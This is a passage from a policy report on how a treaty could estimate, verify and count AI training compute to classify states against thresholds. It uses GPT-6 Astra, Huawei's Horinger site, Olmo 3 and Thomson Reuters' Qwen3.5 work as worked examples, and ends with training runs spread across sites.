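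Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer interpreted this as 100,000 server racks in its article but 100,000 GPUs in its headline. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the first figure is 72 times the second. The rack figure cannot be right, because it would amount to about 18 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million in total by the end of 2025. People can easily catch such an error about the world's most famous model, but might miss it in an estimate for an obscure one.

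A Blackwell chip has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. With 100,000 chips, 90 days and 40 per cent utilisation, the sum is

$$10^5 \times 2.25 \times 10^{15} \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.4 \approx 7 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI has confirmed only the number of chips. Other plausible values for the rest give quite different totals:

| Length of run | Utilisation | Total in 16-bit (FLOP) | Total in 8-bit (FLOP) |
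|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 40% | 7.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 144 days | 50% | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^27 |

Bhatia's published figure of almost 10^27 is well within this range. OpenAI would have had to run 100,000 chips in 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation for about 129 days to reach it. But Bhatia doesn't explain the method behind the estimate, so it may well rest on the same disclosure about chips, and agreement between the two estimates proves little.

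The length of the run is the least certain input to the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, so some of the training presumably happened after that date. *GPT-6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, puts the start of training around January and the end of pretraining around July, followed by reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused for two weeks in August. OpenAI has not confirmed those dates. If they are right, pretraining may have lasted about six months, and at 40 per cent utilisation the total would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP even in 16-bit arithmetic. An outsider who counted calendar days up to the release would count the pause as training.

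The number of chips is also uncertain, because "more than 100,000" is only a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's only Texas site with working chips during those months, had 250,000 H100-equivalents (about 100,000 Blackwell chips) at the start of 2026 and 510,000 (about 200,000 Blackwell chips) from late May. If OpenAI had used the entire site from January to the end of July, at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit precision, the run could have reached about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

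An estimate also depends on which stages of training the chips were used for. OpenAI's Aidan Clark told reporters that the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, according to Lü (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Any reinforcement learning would therefore add to the total. An earlier model's training would not, since OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the EU, that Astra is not a modified version of a previous model.

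The other three methods don't help here. OpenAI has disclosed neither Astra's parameter count nor the cost of the run, and Astra is a reasoning model, so its test scores are a poor guide to the run's size. Even a leaked parameter count could mislead. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", which suggests that it passes data through some of its layers more than once. It would then use each parameter in those layers more times per token than the usual formula assumes, so the formula would underestimate the training compute.

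The estimates for Astra therefore range from 3.5 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of eight. All of them are above 10^26, so the United States would cross that threshold under any of these assumptions. However, a relative threshold of one tenth of Astra's run could be from 3.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What outsiders can see of data centres

Even when a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can still see its data centres. Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* page reported in September 2026 that its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

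Huawei's Horinger site shows how outsiders can track a project when the owner is not very forthcoming. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because it looked complete and the fans on its cooling towers had left coloured streaks in the satellite image, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building's towers but not above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August.

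Epoch combines these dates with a model of the cooling equipment's power, Huawei's statements, and estimates of which chips the company could obtain. It also assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area. Epoch estimates that the site has had 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026, and expects another building to raise that to 104,000 in late December. It bases the December date on a local government notice about the building's completion, plus three months to install the servers.

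Power is a useful measure of a site's computing capacity only if one knows which chips the site uses. Horinger, a 170-megawatt site, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 1,200. An observer who saw 170 megawatts of cooling and assumed Blackwell chips would estimate about 206,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the site's actual capacity.

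Company disclosures are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI said its capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this figure most likely covers only the computing equipment, but gives a 10 per cent chance that it also includes cooling and other overheads. In that case, the power for computing alone would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

Epoch converts the power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices, and got 1.64 million. The two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

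The available figures for Anthropic barely agree. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the gap. The memo could also be wrong, and OpenAI had an interest in how a competitor looked to investors.

### Why capacity is only a ceiling

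A site's computing capacity limits the size of the run it could have carried out in a given time. The earlier upper limit for Colossus 2 was based on 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the site would have 1.1 million from July, which would lower the limit by about a quarter.

The earlier ceiling for Horinger also assumed roughly the capacity that the site should reach only in late December. Its present 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and would pass 10^26 after 36 days. The building that opened in August provides about half of this capacity and could pass 10^26 by itself in about 73 days. A country therefore doesn't need one of the world's largest data centres to cross the higher fixed threshold.

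The upper bound rises if the run lasts longer or better engineers raise utilisation. Over a full year at 60 per cent utilisation, Horinger could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the 90-day figure. Outsiders have no corresponding lower bound, because turning fans show only that the chips are busy. A data centre that answers users' questions all day needs as much cooling as one that is training a model.

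The largest data center in December 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Its owner could have used that computation for one run of over 4 × 10^26 FLOP or for many smaller ones, and the building would have looked the same from above.

Epoch AI's research on chip use suggests that the largest run is normally a small part of a developer's total computing. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, but most of that went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers.

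The Astra estimate is consistent with this. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The central estimate for Astra, 7 × 10^26, is 13 per cent of that, and the published figure of almost 10^27 is a little under a fifth. These shares are rough, particularly since the fleet was growing, but treating OpenAI's capacity as the size of its biggest run would overstate the run several times over.

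Outsiders can't assume that a developer's training runs are growing because its computing budget is. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, but OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

Sharing computing capacity makes it even harder to estimate a run's size from that capacity. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI (xAI's new name), the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, so a run that used the whole site would displace two other companies' work. Google DeepMind uses part of its parent company's large fleet, but outsiders don't know how much. Epoch estimates that DeepMind had between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

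Outside observation is more useful for ruling states out. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit would need about 5,300 H100s, even over a year at 60 per cent utilisation. A treaty body could be fairly confident that a state with fewer chips than that had not carried out such a run at home. To allow for 8-bit training, it could halve the number. But it would first need a good count of the state's chips, and Epoch's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Sales records could fill part of the gap, though a seller may not know where its chips end up.

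Reclassifying states based on their computing capacity would produce false alarms. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in April 2026, more than three times Horinger's capacity in August. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP included none from Malaysia.

### What declarations and inspections would add

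A treaty could require developers, or their governments, to declare large runs. Erben and colleagues propose that a developer notifying the European Commission should provide the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format, the size of the dataset, and the shortest and longest planned duration. This list includes every input that an outsider has to guess for Astra. The developer should already have these figures, because companies that spend so much on computing keep careful accounts.

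Even honest declarations would be slightly inexact. Different software settings can change the count, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators allow a margin of error and accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip.

A dishonest developer could understate the size of a run or not report it at all. To catch understatement, Erben and colleagues suggest dual reporting, in which the developer submits one estimate based on its hardware and another based on the model's architecture. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a false report. Smaller differences would be harder to interpret, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

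A more basic weakness of dual reporting is that both numbers come from the same developer, which could alter them together to understate the size of its run. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reports can't reliably expose fraud and that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

Electricity records would make lying harder. At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including servers and other equipment, 100,000 Blackwell chips would use up to 450 gigawatt-hours in 90 days of training. If OpenAI had declared a run of less than 10^26 FLOP, it would have had to explain what else used roughly six sevenths of that energy. It could still have claimed that the chips were serving users.

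Cloud companies could help test such a claim. They already record, for billing, how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is a strong sign of a large training run. With data on the traffic between chips, a cloud company could distinguish training from other work more reliably. But Erben and colleagues caution that billing records alone give only an upper bound on the size of a run, and that a determined developer could split its work among several cloud companies.

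These records are also most useful when the cloud company is independent of the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so an outside firm has the data. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips, so a regulator would be asking a corporation to confirm its own report. A similar problem would arise under a treaty if a government controlled both the developer and the data centre.

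To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, and could keep a register of big clusters. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. A treaty with a similar rule would have to specify the number format. Horinger, for example, can perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit but half that in 16-bit, so it would exceed the threshold only in 8-bit.

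Employees may know about unregistered runs, and Erben and colleagues recommend protecting those who report violations. They also suggest spot checks in which a regulator compares a model's test scores with its declared compute. Given that method's errors, such a check could reveal a gross understatement but not a run slightly over the threshold.

Inspection would come closest to measuring a run directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much computing power a developer has and how much of it goes to training. Human auditors could do part of this work, but they need access and some trust. Geopolitical rivals would each have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with the chips or the measuring software. They would also worry about what the inspectors might learn, since even a data centre's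 location and capacity can be strategically sensitive.

Engineers have therefore proposed building the measurement into the hardware. A chip could log its own activity in a record that its owner cannot alter. Erben and colleagues note that the technology for a complete system doesn't exist yet and that introducing it would require cooperation among governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed widely about whether it could ever work between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

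Simpler devices might be ready sooner. The UN board describes tamper-detecting meters for existing data centres that could record the chips' power use and the traffic between them. These could confirm that a cluster had been heavily used for three months and that its chips had been exchanging data in the way training requires, but they couldn't reveal the computation itself. The board also suggests data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Inspectors could measure every run inside them, though a state could still train a model somewhere else.

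## Which computation counts towards the size of a run?

Regulators and researchers disagree on which computation counts towards the size of a run. Besides pretraining a model, a developer trains it further in several later stages, generates training data with other models and runs many experiments. Each published rule counts a different part of this work. Depending on the rule, the size of a project with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining could be anywhere from that figure to more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the choice of rule alone could determine whether its home state crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

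The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to "cumulative" training compute. Under recital 111, this includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the broader principle that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

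Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

### What goes into a model besides pretraining

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so it counts under both the Commission's principle and the narrower test. It usually adds little compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put it at around 1 per cent of pretraining compute, and knew of no large model for which it exceeded about 14 per cent. The open model Tülu 405B had one fine-tuning stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 80,000 times less than the original model's training used.

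Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Generating it changes no parameters, but the data can greatly improve a model that later trains on it. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate the data if the data is private, including any samples the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Taken literally, this exclusion would let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

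Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, even if the data is private. Another developer could train a different model on the data, and auditors would struggle to tell which model had produced it. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

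Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computation. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, while all the final training runs together took 1.5 million. The hours are not directly comparable, because the supercomputer had different chips that drew much less power. But by the paper's estimate, generating the data still caused slightly more carbon emissions than the final training runs.

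Developers can also use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", a technique called distillation. Epoch AI asks whether the student's total should include the teacher's training if the teacher generates the student's data. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out, and so do Erben and colleagues if the teacher doesn't change while the student learns. Leaving it out matters less for classifying states if both models come from the same state, because the teacher's run could then itself be the state's largest. But a student of a foreign teacher could be very capable and still have a small total.

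There is sharper disagreement about how to count a model made by combining finished ones. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of its parts for each token. The European Commission would count the compute used to train all the parameters that went into the new model, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that combining existing models creates many new abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute in this way.

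Most of the computing behind Olmo 3 went on experiments rather than the final models, as with OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Development work, such as trying out settings and failed runs, took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours, not counting data generation. The European Commission does not count experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans", and Erben and colleagues do not count discarded branches of training. If AI agents ran the experiments and changed the training recipe themselves, the Commission's wording might no longer exclude them. A treaty would also have to settle whether a very large failed run counts by itself. A market regulator would have no product to inspect, but the state's developer would still have done the computation.

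### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

In reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter. Training on that token then takes the usual six. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore uses the formula

$$\text{RL compute} \approx 8 \times N \times T$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* is the number of tokens generated. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a reference model, which processes the same tokens so that the developer can limit how far the trained model drifts from it. This adds about two operations, for a total of ten. Two honest developers could therefore report totals 25 per cent apart for the same RL.

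The formula also assumes that the model trains on everything it generates. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every token that the model trains on, and the total rises from eight to 26.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move but only about 10^11 to train on it. A count that omitted generation would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include generation because the positions were useful mainly for training that version of the program.

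Generation takes up an even larger share of the chips' time than of the arithmetic. A language model produces one token after another, and the chips spend much of the time moving data instead of calculating. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that generating a batch of attempts took about eight times as long as training on it. The chips assigned to training were idle about 75 per cent of the time. Morrison and colleagues describe the generating side as "functionally identical" to running a model for users at scale.

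This makes the hardware method unreliable for RL. Post-training the Olmo reasoning model from its shared base took about 97,000 H100 GPU-hours. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent utilisation would estimate that this used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But the model trained on only 18.7 billion tokens during RL, which at eight operations per parameter per token comes to 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The outsider's estimate is 29 times as large. Some of the chip time went on other training, and perhaps on attempts the developers discarded, but low utilisation probably explains most of the gap.

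Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for RL. If OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra's pretraining with 30 days of RL on 100,000 Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the RL would have used between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP under Epoch's assumptions. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days still couldn't tell whether the RL alone had exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

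Developers may also run parts of RL on separate chips and could describe those chips as serving a finished model. They would have a reason to, since Ansari found that none of the existing threshold rules imposes any duty on inference. A treaty could close this gap by counting all attempts generated for training, whichever chips produced them.

Some cases would remain unclear, such as when a developer trains a model on its own answers to paying customers, because the same computation both served users and produced training data. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data could be read as counting the computation used to generate all of those answers, including the ones the developer later discarded.

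### How much of the total is reinforcement learning?

Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI. Researchers then developed reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. After that, tripling the compute for later training improved models at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and cost far less.

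Epoch thinks this is why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In its rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training could produce the same overall performance. OpenAI could therefore surpass GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Applying the methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have required more experiments and more training data than OpenAI had time for.

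Including RL in the rule would not have corrected for this. In Epoch's illustration, pretraining costs fall tenfold and total training costs fall ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. The state's measured run would shrink under either rule, even though its best model stayed as good.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 provides an early estimate of how far compute had shifted from pretraining to later training. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of about 20 per cent for the later training's share of its compute, but the GPU-hours suggest a much smaller share. *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the model's training, lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a companion model, 5,000 for creating data and 41,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 chips in what Epoch AI describes as a 55-day run, which comes to about 2.7 million GPU-hours. The later training therefore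 took about 5 per cent of the total GPU-hours, or less than 2 per cent without R1-Zero. Its share of the FLOP was probably lower still, because RL usually has lower chip utilisation.

Detailed accounts from 2026 also show post-training taking a modest share of compute. The training, mostly RL, that turned Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base into a reasoning model took about 8 per cent of that model's GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, gives 4,000 GPU-hours for all training after mid-training, compared with 235,000 for pretraining. Utilisation was 21 per cent in pretraining and well below 10 per cent in these later stages, so they accounted for less than 1 per cent of the FLOP.

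RL had a much larger share of the computation in a model that Thomson Reuters built by training Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 further. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the FLOP for each stage. The table covers the larger of the paper's two models.

| Stage | Nvidia B200 chips | Compute (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 54% |
| Learning from pairs of answers | 64 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1% |
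| RL, excluding scoring | 208, then 224 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 39% |
| Scoring the attempts during RL | 32 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Total | | 4.6 × 10^23 | 100% |

Thomson Reuters used a separate language model to score many of the attempts, and ran it on 32 dedicated chips throughout RL. Counting only the other chips would have missed about an eighth of the RL compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude the training of scoring models but do not mention running them. Chen and colleagues follow the guidelines' hardware method and include the compute used to run the scoring model, which fits the principle of counting everything that contributes to a model's capabilities.

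Their absolute figures look high. They assume 85 per cent utilisation for continued pretraining, well above the usual 20 to 60 per cent, and 35 to 56 per cent for RL. Epoch's assumptions would make the total roughly 2.5 to 7 times lower, at about 7 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

RL and its scoring make up about 44 per cent of the compute in the table, but the table leaves out Alibaba's original training. Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with the earlier Qwen3 models, would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In that case, Thomson Reuters' RL would be 5 per cent of all the computation used to produce the model.

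The share could be much higher at the leading companies, which don't publish such breakdowns. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase compute for post-training (all training after pretraining) tenfold every four months. If post-training began at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. Epoch therefore expected growth at that pace to end within about a year, but no public figure shows what level post-training compute reached.

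### One project under four counting rules

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for RL. It also uses 1 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data and 2 × 10^26 on experiments that it discards. The project has used 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, but its official size depends on the rule:

| Rule | What it counts here | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | No |
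| Erben and colleagues | Pretraining and RL | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| European Commission | Pretraining, RL and private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| MIRI's example agreement | Pretraining and RL, possibly also experiments | 1.1 × 10^26 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. Research on scaling laws related a model's performance to its pretraining compute. Fine-tuning added too little compute to matter. And developers, including other companies that adapt a model, fine-tune it so often that measuring every version would be very burdensome.

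The first reason is weaker now that RL is a major source of improvement, and the second no longer holds for a project like this one, where RL is more than half the size of pretraining. Some researchers have also begun to merge the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* describes a method that mixes pretraining-style data with RL in a single run, so a pretraining-only count would have no clear stopping point.

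Erben and colleagues make an exception to their rule for minor operations. Developers need not track these in detail if they add up to less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. RL is 36 per cent of the total here, so it has to be included. But a developer with 8.5 × 10^25 of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of RL could leave out the RL, which is 19 per cent of the total, and report a run below 10^26 instead of one slightly above it.

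The European Commission lets developers choose how they estimate computation, provided they believe the true total is within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^26 could therefore report 9.3 × 10^25 in good faith. The margin makes sense for estimates made before training ends, but a treaty would be safer if it required a corrected figure afterwards, or a review of any state whose margin of error includes the threshold.

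MIRI's example agreement counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters. It explicitly includes large searches for good training settings if they update parameters, so it could cover many of the discarded experiments. The draft doesn't specify whether such a search is part of the final model's run or a separate run. Including it in the final run could add up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the run's size in this example. Generating synthetic data seems to fall outside the definition, since it doesn't itself optimise any parameters.

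The MIRI draft also treats number formats differently. The Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whether the chip uses 8, 16 or 32 bits per number. MIRI takes either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, the actual count is higher, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the total. If a 32-bit operation counts as two, the equivalent count is higher, and pretraining the example model entirely in 32-bit would add another 7 × 10^25 to MIRI's total. This would seldom happen, since 16-bit training is the norm.

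The choice of rule matters less when runs are growing quickly. The Commission's total is 1.7 times the pretraining-only figure. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler report, a developer's runs would grow by that much in about five months. Counting all the discarded experiments as well would be equivalent to about 13 months of growth. For most states, then, the choice between the narrower rules would affect when they cross a threshold rather than whether they do. It would matter more for a state whose developers stopped just below the threshold.

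A treaty that classifies states should count the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, including generating and scoring attempts, but not discarded experiments. This would cover the main ways of making a model more capable without requiring inspectors to sort through years of small tests. It is harder to decide whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data. Omitting it lets developers move work out of the total, but including it requires them to know how much computation went into data they may have bought.

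Whatever the rule, the treaty body could ask for a separate figure for each stage. Morrison and colleagues recommend such reporting for environmental reasons, and their accounts of Olmo 3 show that it is feasible even for a complex project. The treaty body could then change the rule without asking developers to remeasure old runs. It could also compare states on the same basis, which published figures don't currently allow. The Swiss figure for Apertus, for instance, covers only pretraining.

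### When does an updated model stop being one run?

A developer may keep training a model for years after releasing it. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the model's cumulative training compute can only rise. Suppose pretraining takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer uses another 6 × 10^24 on an update every three months. After a year, the total is 1.04 × 10^26. If each update counted as a new run, the largest run would still be 8 × 10^25, and updates of this size would never take the state past 10^26.

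The Commission's approach is harder to evade, and a developer that already tracks its computing should be able to keep a running total without much work. But the approach fits poorly with a treaty that counts only runs from the past two years. If the latest update sets the date, pretraining from five years ago still counts as long as the developer keeps updating the model. If each part of the total expires separately, a state could drop to a lower tier while its main model was still improving. Dating the total by the latest substantial update would be a reasonable compromise, provided the treaty defined "substantial".

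Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

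Whether a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider can depend on what it knows about the original training compute. If Qwen3.5 took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Thomson Reuters' reported 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP added about 12 per cent, and it would not be a new provider. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, that is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Thomson Reuters' reported figure is 14 times as much, so it would be a new provider if it could not estimate the original compute.

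The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but not which compute counts towards its size. Elsewhere, the guidelines call for developers who start from existing parameters to include the compute that produced them. On that basis, Thomson's total would be about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the figure that Chen and colleagues report. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model's status there is the same either way.

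MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, so inherited compute doesn't need to be added up. The limit also covers any further training of models that predate the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which only MIRI's sets a numerical limit of this kind. Thomson Reuters' work would exceed the limit regardless of the size of Qwen3.5's original run. A separate limit still needs a rule for adding up successive updates, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by dividing its work into many small ones.

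Counting all inherited compute would misclassify states, because anyone who downloaded a model trained abroad with 10^26 FLOP and briefly fine-tuned it would push their state over a 10^26 threshold. Ignoring all inherited compute would miss large models that domestic companies trained in stages. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and pass it to a second company in the same state, which could train it with another 9 × 10^25. Neither company's work would cross the threshold, although the state's developers had trained one model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

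A treaty could avoid both outcomes by counting all the compute that a state's own developers put into a model and its predecessors, and leaving out what came from abroad. Thomson Reuters' model would then add only 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to its state's count, while the two companies' work would count as a single run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

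## Which state does a run belong to when it spans several sites or countries?

When a developer trains a model at several sites in its own country, a treaty body only has to add up the computation from each site. A run that crosses borders is harder, because the treaty needs a rule for deciding which state the run belongs to. Depending on the rule, the same run can put four states, one state or no states above a threshold. Assigning the run to the state where the developer's ultimate parent company is headquartered gives sensible answers in most real cases, and American export officials already apply a similar test to companies that buy or rent AI chips.

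### How a run spreads over several sites

Developers usually spread a run across sites by putting a copy of the model at each one. Each copy processes a different part of the training data and calculates how its parameters should change. The sites then exchange these updates and apply their average to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes a large-scale example. Google divided each copy among the chips of a "SuperPod", a large group of chips with very fast connections, and linked SuperPods in several data centres.

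Sites that exchange updates after every step need fast links. An update for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at about 60 megabits per second, so sending one update would take about 45 minutes. Newer methods therefore let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. Exchanging updates once every 100 steps reduces the data sent to a hundredth.

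Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to spread across sites, because chips that generate attempts can work for a while with slightly outdated parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes RL on a 32-billion-parameter model across a worldwide network that anyone could join. Generating attempts can take most of the computation, so a developer could update its model at home and still do most of its RL computation abroad.

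### Runs that have used several sites

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 chips each, working in step across multiple data centres, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google has not disclosed the number of pods. Each chip peaks at 459 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, so at 40 per cent utilisation one pod could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Google would have needed about eight pods to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time.

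Spreading the run across several data centres wasted little of the chips' time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the system's work for Gemini 2.5 was effective training progress, a measure called "goodput". Goodput was 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run that also used several data centres.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several data centres too, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which notes that the distances between them are not public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions only "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" and gives no FLOP figure.

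Electricity is the main reason to use more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that by November 2026 Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on "scale-across" networks between regions for clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

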